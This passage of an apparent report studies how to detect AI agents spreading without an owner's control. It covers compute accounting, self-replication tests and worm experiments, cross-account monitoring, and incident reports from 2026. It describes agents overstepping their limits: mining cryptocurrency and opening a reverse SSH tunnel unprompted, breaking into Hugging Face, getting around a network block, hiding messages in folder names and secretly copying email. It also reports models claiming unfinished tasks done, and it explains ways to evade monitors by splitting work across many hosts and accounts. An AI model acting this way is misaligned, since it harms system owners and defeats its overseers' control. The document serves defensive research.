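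The assumed speed is fairly generous. For the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip, Denain and Wu assume a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, with most training achieving 15 to 35 per cent of that. At those rates the hidden chips would supply between 2.3 × 10^24 and 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Newer chips or lower-precision arithmetic could raise the total, but not enough to change the conclusion. The project could still fine-tune an existing model or run small experiments.

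Inference can take far fewer chips than training a frontier model. If one copy of a model needs eight chips and can serve 50 agents at once, 2,000 chips can hold 250 copies and run 12,500 agents. That is over 40 per cent of the roughly 30,000 agents that run at once on Anthropic's main research platform. An account of computing power can therefore be accurate enough to rule out the secret training of a frontier model and still miss a large population of agents.

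A fixed percentage error also leaves more chips unexplained as companies grow. Epoch's central estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, so a 2 per cent error would be nearly 35,000 chips. On the same assumptions, those chips could supply about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than a fifth of the estimate for Grok-3, or run about 218,000 agents. A useful metering standard would cap the number of unexplained chips as well as the percentage.

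Repeated measurement can reduce random error. Twelve independent monthly readings, each accurate to 2 per cent, give a yearly average accurate to about 0.6 per cent, or 600 chips out of 100,000. Averaging doesn't help if the same fault affects every reading, or if someone has altered the meter. Checking each cluster separately may work better, because 2,000 missing chips would be 20 per cent of a cluster of 10,000.

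The same 12,500 agents could instead run on other people's machines, with one group of eight chips at each of 250 hosts. At a host with 10,000 chips, a group would take up 0.08 per cent of capacity. No host would notice the group's use in its total usage, and each might have a paid invoice for it. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, one group would cost about $290 to $580 a day and the whole population about $72,000 to $144,000. Those payments, and the names on the accounts, would be easier to notice than the compute.

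### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

Misuse may not appear in the remainder, because an agent can also take chips that the account already lists as busy. A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba discovered such a case while training an agent model called ROME and describes it in *Let It Flow* (2025), its technical report on the model.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. They included attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

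The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred while the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused it. In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Because such a tunnel is opened from the inside, an outside machine can use it to send commands in even if a firewall blocks incoming connections. The agent also diverted graphics chips from training to cryptocurrency mining. According to the team, no prompt had asked for either action, and the tasks didn't require them.

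The match between the two sets of records is good evidence that the agent's actions produced the traffic, but why it acted is less certain. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning. A malicious file in the code the agent was working on could also have triggered it, and the absence of any request in the prompts would not rule this out. The account is the team's own. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) brought the case to wider attention in March, but it relies on the researchers' claims and does not independently confirm them.

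Nothing in the team's description suggests that the agent copied itself or used the proceeds to rent more machines. The case is evidence that an agent can take resources without permission, which is only one of the abilities that proliferation requires.

It also exposes a weakness in the compute account. The team had assigned those chips to training, so records based on job labels would have counted the mining as training, and the remainder would have stayed at zero. The team's first warning came from the firewall, not its training curves. A developer could catch such a diversion by comparing the work a job completes with the chip time it uses. If mining took 5 per cent of the chips' time, training should slow by about that much, but ordinary faults can easily have the same effect. Network records are probably the better alarm, since mining for profit normally requires contact with outside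 machines.

### Estimating compute from outside

Outsiders usually have to begin with the buildings. Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then looks for the outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation that together distinguish them from warehouses. It also searches local permits, which may list the number and size of the generators. From the cooling equipment, it estimates how much power the computers use:

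computer power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch then divides the result by the power each chip and its surrounding equipment need to get an approximate number of chips. If Epoch doesn't know the type of chip, it infers the type from what the owner was probably buying at the time.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the water flow stated in a permit. The method can also fail badly. Epoch once mistook the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for a different type and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands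 of chips.

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80 per cent of its estimates of computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 megawatts and the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips, or about 1.2 kilowatts per chip. A factor of 1.4 would give a range of 169 to 332 megawatts. The 2,000 hidden chips in the earlier example would need about 2.4 megawatts, so even a very good outside estimate would miss them.

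Epoch's database is also incomplete. In December 2026, Epoch estimated that it included 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. It probably omits many sites below 100 megawatts. A developer would struggle to hide a very large new data centre, but a population of agents does not need one.

Chip sales provide a check on the world total of computing power. Epoch estimates them from sellers' revenue, typical prices and published shipment figures. By its count, companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million would have been running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. The remaining 4 to 8 million would mostly have been in transit or awaiting installation, so the gap is not evidence of hidden use. The 2,000 chips that could run 12,500 agents are one in 8,000 of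 a total of 16 million.

Ownership of computing power doesn't reveal who uses it either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, while Google and Meta divide theirs between AI research, advertising systems and other businesses. Google also rents some to outside customers. Because of this, Epoch's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Someone monitoring the site's cooling equipment every day could have missed that a competitor was now using the chips.

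Above all, capacity doesn't show what the chips are doing. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. Even if that is right, the chips there could be training a model, running research agents or answering customers' questions. Company disclosures could settle this, but Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many frontier developers stopped publishing how much compute they used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure for the systems it covers.

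### Telling training from inference

Training a model and serving customers leave different physical traces. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate and exchange results in step, so traffic between them is heavy and their power use can rise and fall in a regular rhythm. When a company serves customers, small groups of chips can work separately, and demand tends to follow users' daily schedules. Someone with a detailed power meter or a view of the building's internal network could look for these patterns, but occasional satellite photographs can't show them.

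Training and inference can be hard to tell apart by their power use. Reinforcement learning mixes long periods of inference with training, and one site can do both kinds of work at once. Operators may smooth out changes in power use to protect the electricity supply, which would also hide the rhythm that distinguishes the two. A developer with something to conceal could run extra calculations to hide that rhythm deliberately.

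Even a perfect test for training would not settle the more important question of whether chips are serving customers or automated researchers, because they do much the same work in both cases. Internal agents might run steadily through the night, but large batches of customer work could produce the same pattern. Data leaving the building could offer a clue, since answers to customers have to be sent out, but confirming it would probably still require the developer's logs.

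Public estimates in late 2026 relied on capacity and company figures rather than on tests of this kind. Epoch sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones, but only to determine when a data centre is operating and what equipment it has. Its estimate of how OpenAI divides compute between research and inference comes from reported figures. The consultancy SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres by satellite, but it sells its model to companies and does not publish it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

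A developer could help test the idea by giving researchers power readings from several weeks of known work without revealing which readings came from which job. The test should include some jobs that staff had disguised, since a method that works only on honest operators would be of little use for finding hidden training.

### Checking who rents the chips

Cloud companies can ask who a customer is, who pays the bill and what the chips are for. Banks have long made similar checks under "know your customer" rules. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

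A rule for large training runs suits its purpose reasonably well. A frontier run needs many chips in one place for weeks, so the rule would cover few customers and a provider could examine each one. The rule would do little about self-improvement at an established developer, because the provider already knows who the developer is and would still have to find out what it was doing with the chips.

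The same rule would miss the 250 groups of eight chips, because a small business might rent that many. Lowering the threshold would also flag many legitimate customers. Suppose a provider has one million accounts, 100 of which belong to agents with no owner. A check that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of legitimate accounts would produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. The provider could reduce the work by looking only at accounts that rent chips continuously, then asking a named person to confirm what is running.

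An agent might also get around an identity check by paying someone to open an account, using a front company or taking over an account whose owner has already passed. Providers would catch some of these cases by checking again when the payment method or pattern of use changes. Outsiders can't judge how well a provider checks identities unless it publishes its results or lets someone test it with false applications.

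The ROME case shows why hosts also need to monitor behaviour. Knowing the customer would not have helped, because the customer was a legitimate research team that did not know what its agent was doing. The firewall caught the problem by monitoring what the machines did. When someone buys an eight-chip server and keeps it in an office, there is no host to check the customer or monitor the server, and the record of the sale may be the only evidence that the chips exist.

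## Looking for agents that run without an owner's control

Records of computing power can miss thousands of agents spread thinly over many hosts, so observers also have to look for the agents themselves. The earliest sign is whether current models can copy themselves and keep the copies running. Later signs come from the traces agents leave as they run and from attempts to find a person controlling them.

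### Testing the skills separately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built *RepliBench* to test four abilities an agent would need in order to spread: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or compute, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping access to that machine while avoiding human control. It contains 20 evaluations made up of 65 tasks. In one task, the agent signs up with a simulated cloud provider. In another, it has to install a copy that can install another copy.

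AISI tested seven leading models. The best scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time would pass about half the time if attempts are independent. That standard is fair for an agent that can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing, but too lenient for one that a single failure would expose. Every model failed a simulated identity check like those banks use.

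AISI argues that a model that can't do the separate tasks involved in replication probably can't replicate, but does not claim that a model that can do them all would succeed. A low score may also understate a model's ability, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, and others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. Developers should check that the model tried before treating a low score as reassuring.

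AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60 per cent of the time. They did best at obtaining compute and money and worst at installing copies and keeping access. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where an agent would have to complete all the stages in sequence without being detected. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four stages would complete the whole sequence only 13 per cent of the time.

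AISI also reported no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. This is reassuring about agents acting on their own initiative, at least up to the end of 2025, but a person can instruct an agent to spread. Whether an agent tries to replicate may also depend on its circumstances. The Shanghai AI Laboratory report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a scenario that tests for self-replication when an agent faces repeated threats of termination.

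### Experiments with the whole process

In 2026 two research teams combined the stages. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working model there, along with the software that runs it as an agent. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table gives some of their results.

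| Model | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Runs in which the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 11 of 59 |

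The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves, because the Claude and GPT weights stay with their developers. The 81 per cent therefore measures skill at breaking in and installing an open model, not whether Claude could escape from Anthropic. Leaving out refusals makes sense for the open models, since anyone who holds the weights can train the model not to refuse. The rates are also imprecise because there were so few runs. Sixteen successes in 48 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22 to 47 per cent.

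Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. This showed that such a chain is possible, but success rates were lower in the team's repeated trials. With the larger Qwen model, 19 per cent of first copies worked, then 9 per cent at the second step and 6 per cent at the third.

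The test left out most of what protects real systems. Each target had one easily exploited flaw, no web application firewall and no intrusion detection. Each also stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack, and every target had suitable graphics chips. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with such chips is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. The agents also didn't have to pay for anything, and nobody tried to remove them.

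In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine, guided by an AI agent. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching a known list of flaws stops them. This worm used an open-weight model, small enough to run on a single graphics chip, to work out a new approach for each machine it met. In 15 seven-day runs on a simulated company network of 33 machines, it installed itself on an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 per cent of the network, and the longest line of copies was about five generations deep.

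Fewer than half of the individual break-in attempts worked, but the worm still spread because different copies kept trying the machines that had resisted earlier ones. Even if an agent's capability scores show a low success rate per attempt, that gives little protection if nobody stops the attempts.

Guan and colleagues made their network easier to spread through than a real one. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The team also wrote tools that handled most of the work of installing a copy. In the main runs, the worm ran its inference on a shared pool of chips that the researchers supplied, so it did not have to start its own model. In a separate test, it started one in 22 of 32 attempts. The reported speed therefore overstates how fast the worm would spread on a real network, and even under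 these conditions it took about five days to reach half the network. The work is a preprint, and the team withheld technical details to prevent misuse, which makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

Together, the two experiments are much better evidence than RepliBench that agents can combine the separate skills into one process. They do not yet show that agents could support themselves or survive an organised effort to remove them. The next result to watch for is an agent spreading through a defended network without purpose-built tools while a security team tries to remove it.

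### What each need leaves behind

Each thing that a lasting population of agents needs leaves a trace, although ordinary activity leaves similar ones.

| Need | Trace | Who holds the record | Ordinary cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Repeated requests with the same instructions, or steady use of graphics chips | Model provider, or the host or owner of the machine | Any product that runs all day |
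| Money | Income that goes almost entirely on more compute, or bills nobody can explain | Payment firms, cloud billing departments | A growing small business, fraud |
| Network access | Transfers of model files, searches for other machines, regular contact between copies | Hosts and network operators | Routine maintenance and software updates |
| A way to restart | The agent comes back after a reboot or under a new account | Hosts and model providers | Automatic recovery software |

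Running such an agent costs little enough to escape notice. Air and colleagues estimate that renting the single chip their smaller models need costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. An agent on a hijacked machine pays nothing, and the machine's owner may notice only slower work and a higher electricity bill.

Copying weights should be easier to spot. The larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes, and moving it causes a burst of traffic, after which a new inference server appears. But companies that work with AI routinely move files of that size. In the experiments, the agents also varied how they moved the files and set up each copy, so a search for one fixed pattern would have missed many copies. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, which Air and colleagues compare with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. An agent that consists only of text files and calls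 a hosted model would produce no large transfer.

The worm built by Guan and colleagues was fairly conspicuous because it contacted other machines in unusual ways and reused stolen login details across the network. The researchers deliberately gave it no way to hide, so a real one would probably be harder to find.

Several times, the agent rewrote its own code after a failure. The researchers could no longer trust what it reported about itself, so they checked each machine independently. Hosts need to do the same, because a log kept on a machine that an agent controls is weak evidence. Records from the network or from the software that runs the virtual machine are much better.

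### Who can see the agent

Whoever runs the model is usually best placed to spot an agent operating without an owner's control. An agent that calls a hosted model sends the provider its instructions, its recent history and the results of its actions. The provider also has an account name, a payment method and a network address, and it could notice the same instructions arriving under fifty names. The company that hosts the agent's loop sees far less, perhaps only a small server that occasionally contacts a model provider, as many legitimate applications do.

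If the agent runs on copied weights, there is no provider to consult. The host can see its chips working steadily day and night but usually has no right to read their output. On a hijacked machine, only the owner or the owner's network administrator may be able to notice the agent. Copies on machines without graphics chips are even harder to detect. In Guan and colleagues' network, the worm's copies on such machines sent their requests to copies that had chips. A machine that answers requests from dozens of unrelated devices could therefore lead investigators to the other copies. They would need to record those connections before shutting the machine down, because the worm redirected requests when a machine became unavailable.

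Two incidents that the cloud security firm Sysdig investigated in 2026 show how what investigators can see depends on whether they can monitor the server running the agent's model. In May, an attacker's agent got into an internal database. Its model ran elsewhere, so Sysdig could see what the agent did but not its reasoning. In June, an attacker ran an automated hacking tool using a model server that Sysdig was monitoring. The tool's requests passed through the server, and Sysdig captured the tool itself.

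Operators of websites that an agent visits can see its requests, and perhaps an unusual speed or pattern of clicks, but they can't tell from these whether a person set the task five minutes ago or nobody has given the agent an instruction for a month.

An agent can also use several providers, so that each holds only part of its record. Liu and colleagues cite data showing that open models made up about a third of usage in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Several firms may host the same open model, so an agent could move between them without changing its behaviour. An intermediary such as OpenRouter might still see all of the agent's requests if it kept using one account.

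### Comparing many accounts at once

Providers normally check each conversation separately. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built an attack to show why this fails. One model split a harmful goal into small tasks that looked like ordinary engineering and sent them to stronger models in separate conversations, none of which contained the whole plan. The directing model solved 37 to 40 per cent of a set of hard security exercises with this help and none without it. A standard monitor caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

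This arrangement would suit a self-spreading agent. It could run a small open model on its own machine and pay for stronger models to handle pieces of a task through many accounts, so that each provider would see only ordinary requests.

Brown and colleagues' monitor first gives every request a suspicion score, then groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, another model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. Most requests never reach this last step, so about 99 per cent of traffic has almost no delay.

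The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic that contained 10 or 100 times as many benign conversations as harmful ones. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, and counted a false alarm whenever the monitor refused a benign conversation.

| Benign traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the harmful | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
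| 10 times the harmful | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times the harmful | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times the harmful | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At a more sensitive setting in the heavier traffic, the new monitor caught 85 per cent of campaigns with a false-alarm rate of 4.3 per cent. The standard monitor needed a rate of 9 per cent to catch as many. The gain is moderate, and Brown and colleagues report that it narrows as benign traffic grows. Even a false-alarm rate of 1.47 per cent is high, because it means about 400 wrongful refusals among 27,200 benign conversations, and a large provider handles far more conversations. For finding agents without owners, it would make more sense to use the groups as leads for a human investigator than to refuse requests automatically.

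Six people with full knowledge of the monitor then spent two months trying to beat it. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could split one attack across several groups, so the team changed the grouping method. They also found that the monitor caught ordinary attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, because attackers reused variants of the same text across accounts.

That second finding is encouraging for detecting proliferation, since agents that copy text files would also repeat themselves. But nobody has tested the method for this purpose. Brown and colleagues looked for hacking tasks, whereas a population of agents might be writing advertisements or answering customers' emails, so a provider would have to group accounts by other features, such as shared instructions, similar memory files, or accounts that open just as others close. It would also see only its own customers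 unless providers agreed to compare records.

### Exposed servers and stolen access

An agent without chips or money could use a model server that somebody else has left open. Many people run open models with a free program called Ollama, which doesn't ask users to log in. Its standard installation accepts requests only from the same machine, but other common ways of installing it expose the server to the internet.

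For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the internet for such servers every day for a year. They found 10,473 on the first day, in February 2025, and 16,059 on the last, an increase of 53 per cent. But the count had reached 16,821 in April 2025 and then fallen by about a third before rising again, so a study that began in April would have found a slight decline.

Over the year they recorded 152,137 different addresses. More than a quarter appeared on only one day, half appeared on five days or fewer, and a tenth appeared on at least 90. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so some of this turnover is probably the same servers moving to new addresses. The turnover is an important baseline for anyone watching for proliferation, because it is normal for a model server to vanish and reappear elsewhere. The five networks with the most exposed servers all belong to cloud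 or hosting companies, so a few firms could warn a large share of the owners.

Xu and colleagues' counts of open servers don't show how often anyone exploits them. Evidence on that comes from decoys, servers that security firms leave open to attract attackers.

- GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* counted 91,403 attack sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026.
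- Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, counted 35,000 sessions on Pillar Security's decoys in December and January.
- Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on its own network of decoys.

These figures can't be added together or read as a trend, because each firm ran different decoys and one attacker can produce thousands of sessions. But they do show that there is demand for stolen inference.

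Much of the demand is commercial. Cohen and Fogel describe an organised business that finds open AI servers and sells access to them. According to SecurityWeek, bots search for the servers, a second service tests them within two to eight hours, and a marketplace offers more than 30 models for cryptocurrency or PayPal payments. This resale could also confuse an investigation, because if an agent bought stolen access, the server's owner would see the marketplace's address and not the agent's.

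Other attackers use stolen access to models to run agents. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs (2026) caught three operators using its decoys as the model behind their own tools. Two of the tools were autonomous systems for testing computer security, and the third was a coding agent with instructions meant to suppress its refusals. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes one operator who sent a decoy a 140,000-character prompt containing an agent's complete instructions, then aimed the agent at another organisation's website. To the website's owner, this would have looked like an attack from an unknown source.

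Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports sustained attacks in which the attackers adapted their tools to how each AI service works. Self-directed agents would be expected to do this, but skilled people do it too. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists stolen credentials and cryptocurrency mining among the same findings, which suggests that the attackers were people looking for profit.

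### Finding the person in charge

An agent that acts autonomously may still have someone in charge. A criminal's or a hobbyist's agent, for example, may work for hours without guidance. To distinguish such agents from those that nobody directs, an investigator can look for a person who profits from an agent, gives it orders or can switch it off.

| Kind of agent | Who profits | Who gives orders | Who can switch it off | What to check |
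|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer's | A business with a name and address | Its staff | Its staff | Ask the account holder what the agent does |
| Hobbyist's always-on agent | Often nobody | Its owner, perhaps rarely | Its owner, who may have forgotten it | Ask the owner to stop it, then check |
| Criminal's | The criminal | The criminal | The criminal, perhaps not completely | Follow the money and look for a control channel |
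| Nobody's | Nobody; income buys more compute | Nobody; old instructions persist | No one party | Remove copies and see whether others replace them |

Money is often the most useful lead because criminals eventually want to spend it. If the proceeds reach a bank account, or an exchange where someone converts them to cash, a person is probably behind the agents. If the agents instead spend what customers pay them on cloud computing, the case for a missing owner is stronger. But an owner could also be reinvesting the proceeds, as a legitimate new business might, so the pattern has to continue for some time before it is useful evidence. Tracing payments can't settle the question for agents that steal everything they use.

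An agent that changes direction for no reason found in its own history, such as one that sells advertising for a month and then suddenly starts attacking a particular company, has probably received orders. Changes in its software are more ambiguous. The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 8.29.26* (2026) notes that the tool Sysdig caught was still under active development, which suggests that a programmer was working on it between sessions. The tool ran for about eight and a half hours on 12 June and returned two days later, which is also compatible with someone starting it by hand. But Guan and colleagues' worm altered its own code without a programmer, and a timer can restart a program. New features that the agent had no evident reason to write would be stronger evidence of a programmer.

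The most direct test is whether the owner can switch the agent off. A host can ask the apparent owner to stop every copy by a certain time, without the host's help, and then check whether they have all stopped. If nobody answers, the host can suspend one account and wait. A paying customer is likely to complain quickly. A hobbyist may learn from the suspension that the agent was still running. A criminal may open another account, so a replacement doesn't by itself show that nobody is in control, and the host has to find out what started it. If another copy of the agent started it on its own schedule, with no message from outside, the host has serious reason to suspect that the agent is running without an owner's control.

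Failing to find a person behind an agent is much weaker evidence than finding one, because criminals work hard to stay hidden. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that Pillar Security traced the resale operation to someone using the alias Hecker. An investigator who had looked at only one hijacked server might have found no owner.

The three tests can disagree. When Alibaba's ROME agent mined cryptocurrency, nobody had ordered it to, but its developers could shut it down. The opposite case, in which someone deliberately releases an agent but can't shut it down, is more dangerous. A criminal might launch a worm and keep collecting money from it, yet be unable to stop the copies. Air and colleagues distinguish between a person who releases a self-spreading agent on purpose and an agent that spreads on its own initiative, but both can lead to the same result. The ability to switch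 the agents off should therefore count for more than the other two tests, and for more than whether someone originally gave permission. Reid and colleagues list agent populations that replicate or capture shared infrastructure without anyone's approval among the failures to guard against, but owners can also lose control of agents they approved.

By these tests, the hijackings that security firms observed between December 2025 and June 2026 appear to have been run by people. The resale operation had a seller, the agents on Zenity's decoys had operators, and Sysdig's attacker was still improving the tool. These cases are evidence that stolen inference can support autonomous agents for hours at a time, which is a precursor to proliferation but falls well short of it.

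### Why one case is weak evidence and growth is strong

Suppose investigators find one agent on a hijacked server and can trace no owner. The following numbers are invented, apart from the number of servers. Of the roughly 16,000 open servers, criminals whom nobody can trace are using 16. Investigators examine a random 5 per cent of all the servers, with their owners' permission. The chance that they find at least one of these cases is:

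1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 56%

So they are more likely than not to find an agent with no apparent owner even if no population of uncontrolled agents exists. If such a population occupied another 100 servers, the chance of finding at least one case would be over 99 per cent. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.8, so a single case, however strange it looks, is weak evidence that such a population exists.

Suppose they repeat the check each month and find one case, then two, then four, then eight. With 16 criminal cases in the background, they would expect to find about one each time, so finding eight would be extremely unlikely. Growth in the number of open servers can't explain the increase either, because at the rate Xu and colleagues measured over the year, that number would rise by about 11 per cent in three months, while the cases grew eightfold.

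This argument depends on measuring the same way each time. A security firm that doubles its decoys will record more attacks even if attackers do nothing new, and publicity about one case makes people report others. Investigators need to use a fixed set of decoys or a random sample of the same size each time, and to keep the same definition of an ownerless agent.

Growth could also come from a newly active criminal group. It is stronger evidence of agents spreading on their own if the hosts share no administrator or software supplier, because one corrupted software update could put the same agent on thousands of machines at once. If a single control server started all the copies, the connections between them form a star, probably with a person at the centre. If copies started other copies, the connections form a tree, and removing the first machine leaves the others running. Small inherited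 changes in the agents' instructions could help investigators reconstruct the tree when network records are incomplete.

A family tree of copies does not prove that nobody controls the agents, since a criminal's worm would also produce one. Agents that keep returning after being removed are stronger evidence, especially when the new copies share their ancestry with the earlier copies and appear on hosts that had no connection with those copies.

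## Collecting and reading incident reports

Investigators cannot examine every server, so most public evidence of agents acting without permission comes from incident reports. Many reports omit the details needed to tell which scenario, if either, an incident fits. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, keeps a ledger of 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents caused harm that their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, reports gave the exact model and version for only 12 per cent of these incidents, and a full account of the root cause for 24 per cent. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days.

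### What a report should record

The table lists six details that help distinguish the two scenarios. The last column gives these details for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Detail | Why it matters | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Shows whether the model is new and internal, or old and widely available | An internal research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol |
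| Who ran it, and why | Separates tests, ordinary use and crime | OpenAI, to test hacking skill |
| Start and discovery dates | Give the detection delay | First forbidden internet access by 26 May; attack from 11 July; traced on 20 July |
| Who discovered it | Shows whose monitoring works | Hugging Face caught the attack; OpenAI later found the source |
| Whether copies or access persisted | Bears most directly on proliferation | Keys left behind still worked on 19 July |
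| How it ended | Shows whether one party could stop it | OpenAI stopped the tests, then shut the model down |

When agent activity resumes after a shutdown, an incident report needs to explain what started the later agents. Otherwise, readers could mistake the activity for a population surviving removal. On 5 July, OpenAI took offline an internal package server that its agents had broken into and used as a message board. It brought a rebuilt server online the next day and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had made a new message board on the rebuilt server, this time writing their messages in folder names. OpenAI had started these new agents itself. It had also trained their model while the old board was in use, so they may have learned the habit in training.

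Access can also outlast the agents that gained it. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. An investigator who checked only whether the original agents were still running would have missed this.

Reports should also include details that let a victim and a developer match their records, at least in a confidential version. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without learning which model was behind them. OpenAI linked the breach to its model after it found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that OpenAI's agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same storage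 account and the address of OpenAI's package server.

An outside review can miss important evidence if its scope is too narrow. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates include the attack but not the warning signs in May and June, or OpenAI's response afterwards. A report should state which dates the review covered and which records the reviewers could see.

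### The main cases of 2026

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model enters a third party's system during a test | January | August | September |
| Meta agent's bad advice exposes internal data | March | Exposure lasted about two hours | About a week later |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
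| Incident involving Google's Gemini | May | By September | September |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Government told on 10 September, after 84 days |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Attack disclosed 16 July; source disclosed 21 July |
| OpenAI model in training gets around a network block | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |
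| OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy email secretly | A few weeks before 18 November | By 18 November | 18 November |

The incidents differ greatly in severity. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes how one Anthropic model attacked a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloading user data and deleting records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. The OpenAI agent that wrote the email scripts never ran them. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reports that an agent at Meta posted incorrect advice on an internal forum without permission, and a person who followed it exposed the data.

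The September network case led to the most drastic response. The model gained limited internet access by exploiting a fault in the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's statement of 18 November.

Most of these agents came from a few developers' tests and training runs, and no case has been shown to involve a lasting population of agents. Once developers knew which agents were responsible, they could stop them, though OpenAI needed several rounds of shutdowns. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model family behind the Hugging Face attack, then found and stopped another version on 29 July.

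### Who noticed, and how late

Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

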